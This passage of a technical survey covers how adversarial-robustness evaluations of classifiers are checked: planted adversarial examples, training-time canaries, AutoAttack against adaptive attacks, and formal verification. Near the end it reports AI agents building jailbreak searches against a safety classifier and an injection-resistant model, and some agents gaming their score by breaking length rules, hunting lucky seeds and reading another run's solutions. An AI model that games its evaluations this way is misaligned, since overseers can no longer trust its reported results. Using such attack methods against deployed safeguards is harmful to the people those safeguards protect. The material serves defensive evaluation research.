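4. Train a new readout that puts the original and the 999 inner images in class 0 and the planted image in class 1.
5. Rescale the new readout's weights so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones.
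6. Run the original attack, with its original settings, from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any image within ε that the new model puts in class 1.
7. Draw 400 more random images, half of them from the corners, and check whether any of them falls in class 1.

The readout must separate the two classes perfectly, since otherwise the planted image might not be an adversarial example. If the readout can't do this, the evaluator skips the image. Zimmermann and colleagues report that this happened with only a few images, all for one randomised defence. The rescaling in step 5 matters because very large or very small logits can make a weak attack fail, and the test should keep that obstacle if the defence has it.

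The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. The success rate of random sampling on the same images shows how easy the test was.

A simplified example shows why a working gradient attack should do much better than random sampling. Suppose the features are the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The readout adds up the pixel changes, counting each one as positive if it goes in the same direction as in the planted image and negative if it doesn't. The original image scores 0, the planted image scores 3,072ε, and the model switches to class 1 halfway, at 1,536ε. A random corner image typically scores within about 55ε of zero because its positive and negative changes nearly cancel. No practical number of random samples would therefore reach class 1. The gradient gives the right direction for every pixel, so a single step of the fast gradient sign method lands on the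 planted image. In a real network, the features depend on the pixels in more complicated ways, so the attack may need many steps.

### Setting the difficulty

Any attack passes a test that is too easy, but even a good attack may fail one that is too hard, because the planted example may be harder to find than the defence's real weaknesses. The evaluator can make the test harder by drawing more inner images, which forces the readout to put more of the perturbation set in class 0, or easier by planting more than one example. The evaluator can also move the boundary between the classes, since many boundaries separate the samples perfectly. The closer the boundary is to the planted image's features, the fewer other images count as successes.

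Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack finds nearly all the planted examples. They set the pass mark at 0.95, or at least 487 of the 512 CIFAR-10 images they used. An attack that doesn't reach the mark at any difficulty fails. Otherwise, the evaluator compares its score with that of random sampling at the same difficulty. A score of 0.97 is very little evidence that an attack is strong if random sampling scores 0.90.

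This procedure lets evaluators keep making the test easier until their attack passes, so a score means little unless they also report the score for random sampling.

One experiment suggests that the difficulty setting works as intended. Zimmermann and colleagues ran three attacks on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, which is designed to keep the features of different classes far apart. The defence had 32.32% robust accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD, and 0.71% under FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. FAB also did best on the test with planted examples. When Zimmermann and colleagues moved the class boundary closer to the planted image, the scores of PGD, APGD and random sampling fell, but FAB still found every planted example.

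### Two versions for detectors

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. In the regular version of the test, the evaluator draws new corner images until the detector accepts one, then plants it. The attack has to find a class 1 image that the detector accepts. The evaluator also puts some accepted images from outside the perturbation set in class 1, because some attacks need a harmless image of the other class to imitate.

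An attack that ignores the detector can pass the regular version if the detector happens to accept most images near the original. This can happen because the detector's designers tuned it for a different classification problem. To guard against this, the evaluator also runs an inverted version, planting an image that the detector rejects and reversing the detector's decisions, so the attack must find an image that the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail the inverted version if the detector is lenient and the regular version if it is strict. An attack has to pass both, so its result is the lower of its two scores.

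### Thirteen published evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using the original code and settings where possible. They then repeated the test with a stronger attack on each defence, which lowered its robust accuracy by at least 12%.

| Defence | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | Fail | Pass |
| Thermometer encoding | Fail | Pass |
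| Error-correcting output codes (Verma and Swami) | Fail | Pass |
| Fixed class prototypes (Pang and colleagues) | Fail | Pass |
| Teacher-guided training (Sarkar and colleagues) | Fail | Pass |
| Detector based on changes in confidence (Roth and colleagues) | Fail | Pass |
| Detector based on feature attribution (Yang and colleagues) | Fail | Pass |
| Separated features (Mustafa and colleagues) | Fail | Fail |
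| Mixup inference (Pang and colleagues) | Fail | Fail |
| Adversarial Interpolation | Fail | Fail |
| Honeypot detector (Shan and colleagues) | Fail | Fail |
| Feature Scatter | Pass | Pass |
| Mixed-precision ensemble (Sen and colleagues) | Pass | Pass |

Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences involved, so those nine failures only confirmed a known problem. The results for the other two defences, one by Sarkar and colleagues and one by Yang and colleagues, are more informative because nobody had yet shown that their evaluations were wrong.

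The attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence found only 4% of the planted examples, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to a mistake in how the evaluation code handled batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance. During training, a network calculates these statistics from the current batch of images, but once training is finished it should use fixed values saved from training. The original code had not frozen the statistics, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. They report the two changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

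The attack used against Yang and colleagues' detector targeted only the classifier. It scored 0.26 on the regular version of the test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a version of PGD that also makes the image's features resemble those of a harmless image, so that the detector accepts it. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues applied the test to *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that was not among the thirteen. The original attack passed on only 60% of the images, which is consistent with the large drop in accuracy they achieved with stronger attacks. Two of the test's four designers, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on this evaluation, but the result is still useful evidence. The test was two years older than the defence, so they could not have designed it to fit this case.

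All thirteen defences in the original study had serious weaknesses. The study therefore shows that the test catches many bad evaluations, but not how often it would wrongly reject a good evaluation of a robust defence.

### Two flawed evaluations that passed

The defence by Sen and colleagues takes a majority vote among three networks. One uses full precision, and the others use only 2 or 4 bits for their weights and activations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that the original code already included a BPDA-style estimate of the gradient, which helps explain why the attack could find planted examples.

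The evaluation's mistake was using the attack to push each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label. The two labels are the same when the model is right, but when it is wrong, pushing the image away from the predicted label may correct the error. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack breaks 500 of those. The robust accuracy should be 30%, but if the attack also corrects 50 of the 200 images the model had wrong, the evaluator reports 35%.

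The binarization test can't detect this mistake because the two-class model always classifies the original image correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the mistake to an integration bug, where a function works properly but another part of the program calls it with the wrong inputs. An evaluator can prevent this error by counting as a failure every image that the model misclassifies before the attack.

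Feature Scatter passed for a different reason. Random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't lower this figure even by increasing the number of inner images from 999 to 9,999. They suspect that many more inner images might have made the test hard enough. By their own rule, a high score on such an easy test is weak evidence that the attack works, so the result is better described as "inconclusive" than as a "pass". Feature Scatter's results at larger perturbation limits and under gradient-free attack also look suspicious.

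### Four successful attacks that failed

Four of the stronger attacks also failed the test, although they had greatly reduced the measured robustness of the defences. The adversarial examples they found are still valid, but a failing score means that some of the images they did not break may also have adversarial examples.

For mixup inference, the researchers who designed the stronger attack had themselves noted that it could be improved. The attacks on Adversarial Interpolation and the defence by Mustafa and colleagues came from AutoAttack's standard collection, and nobody had adapted them to these defences. For the honeypot detector, Zimmermann and colleagues think that a more powerful attack may exist that nobody has found. (This defence deliberately plants weaknesses in a network to lure attacks into places where it can recognise them. The binarization test uses the same idea to examine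 the attack.)

The test may also have been harder than the real task for some of these attacks. The results for Mustafa and colleagues' defence are evidence against this in at least one case, because FAB found adversarial examples that APGD had missed.

### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing the binarization test as a necessary condition for a reliable evaluation. If an attack can't find adversarial examples that certainly exist in a close copy of the model, its failures on the original are poor evidence of robustness. Passing is not a sufficient condition, because an attack that passes may still miss weaknesses that matter.

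This test can't reveal a bad choice of loss, because cross-entropy has no loss error when there are only two classes. A high score is therefore evidence only about the attack's search. Even an attack that finds every planted example could miss real ones in the original model because of its loss.

The planted example may also be easier to find than the real ones. It sits at a random corner, and the evaluator trains the readout to recognise it. Real adversarial examples may occupy a much smaller part of the perturbation set, or the attack may have to pass through images with a lower loss to reach them. The new readout may remove an obstacle in the old one, because rescaling the logits preserves their range but not all the other properties of the original layer.

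The evaluator also can't use the score to estimate the error in the robust accuracy and correct it, because an attack that finds 97% of the planted examples won't necessarily find 97% of the real ones.

The test also works only if the evaluator can replace the readout. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two defences without an ordinary linear readout. They trained an ensemble of two-class readouts for one and used two of the existing class prototypes for the other. They expect this to be harder for some designs, such as classifiers that compare how likely an image is under several generative models, and they advise the designers of unusual defences to build their own tests.

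Planted weaknesses can also show how well people search for attacks on language models. *Competition Report (2024)* describes a contest in which the organisers trained secret trigger phrases into five language models and asked teams to find text that made the models give harmful answers. There were 12 valid submissions with one phrase per model, and only one of these 60 phrases produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger, although one team recovered a trigger exactly. The organisers knew how harmful the answers were with the planted triggers, so they could see how far each search fell short.

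### Canaries inserted during training

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) proposed planting examples before the defence is trained. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors insert records called canaries into a model's training data and test whether the trained model reveals them.

Their canaries are ordinary training images with wrong labels. The auditor first trains a reference model on the unaltered data, then looks for images that an attack could easily push across the boundary between two classes. For each image that the reference model classifies correctly, let m(x) be the logit of the true class minus the logit of the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit. The auditor calculates

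s(x) = m(x) − ε · ‖∇ₓm(x)‖₁

The last term is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes for all the pixel values, which is the largest possible drop in the margin under a linear approximation. If the margin is 2, the slopes add up to 100 and ε is 8/255, the score is about −1.1, so a small perturbation should be enough to change the answer.

The auditor takes the images with the lowest scores, usually 1% of the training set (500 images for CIFAR-10), and changes each label to the runner-up class without altering the image. The auditor then trains the defence on this data and checks which canaries it has learned, meaning it gives them the wrong label. For each of those, the auditor runs 20 steps of PGD to try to restore the true label within the perturbation limit. Jung and Szyller call this recovery.

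The table shows their results for three forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. MART is a version that gives more weight to images the model gets wrong. The last column shows an ordinary attack's success rate on correctly classified test images.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered | Ordinary attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.31% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 36.82% |
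| MART | 52.72% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 35.49% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 38.65% |

PGD changed the model's answer much more often on canaries than on ordinary images, and did so with smaller perturbations. On a model with standard adversarial training, PGD recovered 61.13% of the learned canaries at half the usual perturbation limit. Jung and Szyller conclude that average robust accuracy hides weaknesses that their audit exposes, and that defences with similar averages can behave quite differently on canaries.

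The comparison with ordinary attacks is unfair, though, because the auditor chose the canaries for being easy to push across a boundary, and the test images were not selected this way. The attack also has a different task, since it moves a canary from a wrong answer to the right one.

Jung and Szyller's control experiment suggests that the selection explains most of the result, because changing the labels made wrong answers more common but no easier to reverse. They matched each of the 500 canaries with a training image of the same class and a similar score, whose label they left unchanged. The trained model gave the runner-up label to 23.80% of these controls. PGD restored the true label for 99.16% of those misclassified controls, compared with 91.10% of the learned canaries. It also used smaller perturbations, averaging 2.82/255 for the controls and 3.87/255 for the canaries.

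Another experiment varied how many copies of each canary went into the training data. With no copies, the model gave 17.0% of the canaries the wrong label anyway, and PGD recovered 65.88% of those. The recovery rate was similar with one copy, at 65.60%, but fell to 35.88% with ten copies, although the model had learned many more canaries. This may help explain the low recovery rate for TRADES, which learned nearly all of its canaries. That rate alone is not enough to conclude that TRADES is more robust.

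Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences, which guarantee that no perturbation within a calculated radius changes the model's answer. With randomised smoothing, the average guaranteed radius (in Euclidean distance) was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. With CROWN-IBP, whose radius limits the largest change to any pixel, the average was 0.0090 for canaries and 0.0459 for ordinary images, and about 4.6% of the canaries had no guarantee at all. PGD recovered some canaries but never within their guaranteed radius, so they found no violated guarantees. They did find that the guarantees can be much weaker for some images than on average. The radii don't depend on how well an attack searches, so they are stronger evidence than the recovery rates.

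### Testing the attack or testing the model

The binarization test plants an adversarial example in a model, so that one is certain to exist, and checks whether an attack can find it. The canary audit also plants something in the model, but it uses a fixed attack to look for inputs on which the model is especially weak. It doesn't guarantee that a perturbation within the limit can restore a canary's true label, so when PGD fails to restore the label, the auditor can't tell whether the attack was too weak or no such perturbation exists.

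The audit can therefore underestimate vulnerability in the same way as an ordinary evaluation. Jung and Szyller's attack starts from the unperturbed canary and counts a recovery only if the image after the 20th step has the true label. It would miss a canary that PGD recovers at step 12 but loses by step 20. Using more steps and random restarts, and keeping the best image, would either raise the recovery rates or confirm that they were already accurate.

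The canary audit also takes more computation than the binarization test. The binarization test trains only a small readout for each image and leaves the rest of the defence unchanged, while the audit needs a new training run of the whole defence and usually another for the reference model. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, each run took about 80 minutes on one high-end processor, while attacking 500 canaries took about 36 seconds. The audit also examines a retrained model instead of the evaluator's original one. An evaluator using both methods should start with the binarization test, because the audit's recovery rates are hard to interpret until the evaluator knows that the attack can find adversarial examples that exist.

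## Choosing between standard attack suites and attacks built for one defence

An evaluator whose attack proves too weak can replace it with a standard suite, a fixed set of attacks that runs on almost any classifier without tuning. Or they can study the defence and build an adaptive attack for it. A suite gives results that are comparable across models, but a defence may have weaknesses that no attack in the suite can exploit.

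### What AutoAttack runs

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, the standard attack suite for image classifiers, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They wanted a test whose result would not depend on how well the evaluator chose the settings. AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and an attack that uses no gradients.

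APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, requires the user to set only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range. This is too large for a fixed step size, so APGD uses it to explore and then reduces it to narrow the search. With 100 steps, it reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last review raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last review and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

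APGD adjusts its step size automatically, which guards against a badly chosen one. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. The average gain was modest. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the PGD version that most often did best and 54.00% under APGD. Switching that PGD version to the margin loss lowered the figure to 50.42%, so the loss mattered more than the step size.

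The first APGD attack uses cross-entropy. The second uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 4 and 1, the loss is −1/4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −100/400, which is the same, so inflating the logits can't hide a model's gradients. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. That version needs at least four classes, so evaluators have to change the loss to run AutoAttack on the two-class models of the binarization test.

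The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat and moves towards it. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it avoids the rounding that can block attacks that use cross-entropy. The fourth, Square Attack, guards against masked gradients by changing randomly placed squares of the image and keeping the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

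The table shows the robust accuracy that each attack left on five models. The limit is about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images (Carmon and colleagues) | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| Defence with very large logits (Atzmon and colleagues) | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
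| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% | 68.7% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

Each attack does badly on at least one defence. APGD with cross-entropy left Adversarial Interpolation's robust accuracy above its published figure, so an evaluator who ran only this attack would have confirmed a claim that was 32 points too high. FAB broke no images on k-winners-take-all. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable across all the models, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model, while cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points behind.

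Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which the model's designers had obtained using an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

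### Combining results image by image

An image counts as broken if any attack breaks it, so adding a weaker attack can still lower robust accuracy a lot. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, attack A breaks 400 of them, and attack B breaks 350, including 100 that A missed. Robust accuracy is 50% under A alone but 40% under both, because only 400 images survive both attacks.

Two attacks that search in different ways are more likely to complement each other than two versions of PGD. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's study, the best single attack reduced robust accuracy to 29.10%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 26.93%.

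Running the attacks in sequence also saves computation. AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, so B would process 500 images instead of 900.

Randomised models need more care because they sometimes make mistakes by chance. If a model misclassifies ordinary images one time in twenty, four useless attacks that each get one attempt would together appear to break about 19% of the images. Croce and Hein classified each attacked image five times and, for each image, used the attack that fooled the model most often. In three of their nine randomised tests they also left out FAB, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can undo its success. Accuracy under AutoAttack was still lower than published in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

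### Thirteen defences under adaptive attack

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, published the same year, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen defences from leading conferences with adaptive attacks, which are built for one specific defence. They found every defence substantially less robust than claimed. They report that almost all the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, although their own case notes say that four of the thirteen papers contained none.

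The improved attacks were usually simpler than the originals and used only known techniques. Two cases show what went wrong.

The first defence is the diverse ensemble whose designers had stopped PGD after only ten short steps. They had run several other attacks, but most were similar to PGD. Two results suggested a problem with the evaluation. The ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, and PGD tended to do worse than an attack that differed only in its starting point. Tramèr and colleagues kept the perturbation limit at 0.01 and strengthened the attack one change at a time.

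| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| An attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the boundary inwards | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the survivors | 0% |

None of these changes depends on how the defence works. The original evaluation had a large search error, and AutoAttack guards against most of the same faults because it sets its step size automatically and uses varied attacks. This case is therefore a better argument for AutoAttack than for adaptive attacks.

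The second defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, did need its own attack. A classifier first chooses a class, and then that class's detector decides whether to reject the image. Each detector is adversarially trained to reject altered images from other classes. The designers built a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold.

The original attack used a flawed loss. Once it had fooled the classifier, it raised the scores of the wrong classes' detectors in general. But if the classifier labels an image "dog", only the dog detector can reject it, so raising the ship detector's score uses up part of the 8/255 limit without helping the attack. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score in the classifier and in its own detector together, and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The designers had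 also proposed a version that drops the classifier and picks the class whose detector scores highest. Its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training.

More steps and restarts would not have corrected that loss. AutoAttack would not have helped directly either, because it cannot account for a detector that rejects images.

Not all the other defences failed as completely. Mixup inference, which averages predictions over blends of the input with other images, fell from about 57% accuracy to 43.9%, slightly above the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence. A defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image kept 15% accuracy, and further attacks suggested that its network was somewhat robust. "Broken" here means that the published claim was wrong, so a broken defence may still have some robustness.

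### Defences that a fixed suite cannot anticipate

Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. If so, passing a fixed suite is only a sanity check. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they examined. It only partly succeeded against two of these, which their own attacks broke completely. For example, AutoAttack left a network defended by k-winners-take-all with 18.5% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced another network with the same defence to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 nearby points.

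A more recent defence illustrates this argument even better. It adds a dummy class for each of the K real classes, giving the model 2K outputs. It trains the network to classify adversarial examples of a cat, for instance, as "dummy cat", and at test time it maps "dummy cat" back to "cat". When an ordinary attack lowers the cat logit, the network classifies the image as "dummy cat" and the defence still returns the right answer.

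Yu and colleagues built an attack, DAWA, that lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy partner together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading version of this defence kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 29.52% under DAWA. DAWA pushed accuracy below AutoAttack's result within three steps. This speed suggests that adversarial images were easy to find once the attack had the right goal, and that AutoAttack fell short mostly because it optimised the wrong loss.

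The public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench* (2020) runs AutoAttack on every model but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, partly to discourage designers from fitting their defences to the suite.

### The same problem in graph networks

Evidence from outside image classification comes from graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as research papers connected by citations. An attacker changes their answers by adding or deleting links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and found that hardly any had faced an adaptive attack. The usual test was to attack an undefended model and reuse the altered graph on the defended one.

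They chose seven defences before running any experiments, covering the main types and usually taking the most cited of each. This makes the sample more informative than a list of defences already suspected of being weak. They also retuned the defences to be as robust as possible. To summarise robustness over many attack sizes, they measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of changed links. Adaptive attacks reduced this area by 40% on average, which is a relative drop, not 40 points of accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network against attacks on the whole test set.

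Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested whether the altered graphs could serve as a standard suite. They took the strongest attack on each of eight models, including the undefended one, and applied it to all the others. They did this for attacks before training and for attacks after it. In 15 of 16 cases, the most effective attack on a model was the one built for it.

The clearest example is SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph before using it and so filters out most added links. When tested with attacks that change the graph before training, it scored between 0.14 and 0.29 on graphs altered to attack other models, where 0 means no better than ignoring the links. SVD-GCN looked reasonably robust, since the undefended network scored 0.12 against its own strongest attack. An attack restricted to changes the filter lets through reduced SVD-GCN's score to 0.02.

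That attack took about three days to develop, while a first attack on another defence took half an hour. Such differences in effort make adaptive results hard to compare. If one defence keeps 40% accuracy after an afternoon of expert work and another keeps 35% after two weeks, we can't tell which is more robust. A fixed suite gives every model the same test, but its ranking can still be wrong because the suite may work much better on one model than on another.

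### What the standard suite wastes and misses

AutoAttack is slow. Pan, Wu and colleagues report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) that it took about 115 and 177 hours to evaluate the two leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, using one older data-centre processor.

Much of this work finds nothing on ordinary robust models. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched AutoAttack's components on and off for four CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images. The table shows results for an adversarially trained network and one that masks its gradients. Success rates are per image, and query counts include both forward and backward passes.

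| Attacks run | Robust network: success | Queries per image | Masked network: success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| Plus targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| Plus FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| Plus Square | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the robust network, FAB and Square used 78% of the queries without breaking another image. The other two adversarially trained models gave almost the same result. On the masked network, Square raised the success rate by 10.9 points. Melis and colleagues conclude that FAB and Square aren't worth the queries they use on models that don't mask their gradients. But an evaluator often doesn't know in advance whether a model masks its gradients.

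As a compromise, an evaluator could save compute by running both APGD attacks on every image and then trying Square on a random sample of the survivors, the images that neither attack broke. On the masked network, Square broke about 45% of the survivors, so a sample of ten would have missed the problem less than 1% of the time. If Square could break only 1% of the survivors, the evaluator would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance of at least one success. Any success is a reason to run Square on all the survivors.

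Pan and colleagues' attack does slightly better than AutoAttack with far less computation. It takes up to 150 steps per target class and halves its step size every 30. For the first ten steps of each 30-step block, it may exceed the limit by one step size. With a limit of 8/255, it first searches within 12/255, then returns to 8/255. In the next block, it starts within 10/255. At every step, it clips a copy of the image to the real limit and checks whether the copy fools the model, so every success it reports is within that limit.

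This attack left lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, using on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. But the differences in robust accuracy were tiny. For the 30 CIFAR-10 models with detailed results, the median difference was about 0.1 percentage points and the largest was 0.71.

The extra successes reveal real search errors. On one model, the new attack broke every test image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It never broke ten of them, and it broke the other eight in 5% to 47% of the runs. More restarts would therefore have found some of the adversarial examples it missed, but probably not all.

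The attack uses little compute mainly because it tries few target classes, stops at the first success, and restarts only on images that came close to an error. Exceeding the limit matters less. Without that feature, the attack left 73.71% accuracy on the top CIFAR-10 model, the same as AutoAttack. This approach works if the gradients are informative. If a model masks its gradients, an image can seem far from an error because the attack is failing, and the attack then doesn't restart on it. Pan and colleagues' method also has no gradient-free component to catch such a case.

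Two earlier studies had found room for improvement. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) saves computation by setting aside images that look hard to break, so it takes the same risk. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to assemble one suite for ℓ∞ limits and one for ℓ2, developing each on a single CIFAR-10 model. On 45 leaderboard models, these suites matched or beat AutoAttack and another automatic ensemble in all but one case, and they produced a new lowest robust accuracy for 29 of the models.

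For conventional adversarially trained models, AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy is usually within a fraction of a percentage point of the estimate from stronger general attacks. For a defence with an unusual mechanism, such as dummy classes, it can be tens of points too high. Evaluators should spend expert time on those defences first, and count an image as broken if either AutoAttack or a new attack succeeds on it.

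### Can AI agents build the adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and that no tool would evaluate every defence comprehensively. *Claudini* (2026) tests this with AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own. The agents designed algorithms that search for attack texts, short strings that make a language model produce a chosen output when added to a prompt.

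Each agent received a library of 33 published algorithms with their results, a scoring program and a fixed computing budget. It read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it, checked the score and started again. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested those algorithms on 40 others. The best published algorithm succeeded on 48% of these requests. Two independent runs of 100 attempts each produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%. The researchers picked the algorithm with the highest test score from each run, which makes these two figures somewhat optimistic. But the gap between 48% and 80% is 13 of the 40 requests, which is probably too large for selection alone to explain.

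In another experiment, the agents practised on three unrelated models with random strings of text as the required output. The researchers then applied the resulting algorithms to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best of 25 earlier methods succeeded on 82%, even after an automatic search used 100 trials to find good settings for each method.

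The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When the researchers removed the library and left only GCG, the standard gradient-based method, the lowest training loss that Claude Opus 4.6 reached rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03 (lower is better). The best published method with tuned settings reached 1.70, so neither agent beat existing methods without the library. Both still had internet access, and Claude used it to find one of the missing methods. Even with the full library, most of the progress came from combining known techniques and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again.

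These results refute the claim that fitting an attack to a particular model always takes a human expert. They don't yet show that agents can do everything Tramèr and colleagues did. In *Claudini*, the researchers supplied the loss and the agents found better ways to minimise it, which reduces search error. With asymmetrical adversarial training, the loss was wrong, so a better algorithm for minimising it would not have corrected the mistake.

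A closer test is AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to break 75 defences against adversarial examples. *Claudini* cites a best success rate of 21% on real defences and 75% on simplified exercises. Newer agents would probably do better, and *Claudini* describes its results as a lower bound on what agents can achieve.

Agents also introduce a new source of error, because they may improve the score without improving the attack. After one agent ran out of legitimate ideas, it made the added string longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds. The training loss fell sharply, but the results on new requests did not improve. Another agent read the solutions of a separate run on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and return to an earlier point. Evaluators who use agents should therefore keep the test inputs out of their reach and use a program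 the agents cannot change to check that the attack stays within its limits.

*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand attacks from such agents. This would make adaptive attacks much easier to build, but it would not standardise them. The two runs against the safeguard model produced very different algorithms, and another run might produce a third. A leaderboard could add the algorithms that agents discover to its standard suite, but they would then be static attacks like the rest, and designers could fit the next defence to them.

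## Bounding the remaining error with formal verification

Some images survive even the strongest attack, but this doesn't prove that the model is robust on them. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no image in the perturbation set makes the model err. If it succeeds for an image, no attack can break that image within the set, whatever loss or search method the attack uses.

Suppose 470 of 1,000 test images survive every attack, and a verifier proves that 400 of these are robust. The true robust accuracy on the 1,000 images then lies between 40% and 47%. Any vulnerable image that the attacks missed must be among the 70 unresolved ones, so the loss error and the search error together can't exceed 7 percentage points. Both errors may be zero, since all 70 images could be robust and the verifier too weak to prove it.

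Further attacks or verification narrow the range. If a longer run proves 30 of the 70 images robust and finds adversarial examples for another 20, the true figure lies between 43% and 45%, and the original attacks overstated robustness by 2 to 4 points. This reasoning requires the attack and the verifier to use the same model, images and perturbation set, and it can't reveal an error in that set.

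### A proof for a network with two neurons

Many verifiers are designed for networks of ReLUs, neurons that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative value with 0. Take a network with one input x, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)
- m = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂

Here m is the correct class's lead over the other class, so the verifier has to show that m is always positive.

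The fastest method, interval arithmetic, computes each neuron's range separately. Since h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, m is at least −0.4. This bound is too low to prove that m is always positive, because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, which can't occur together since h₂ is 0.5 when h₁ is 1.

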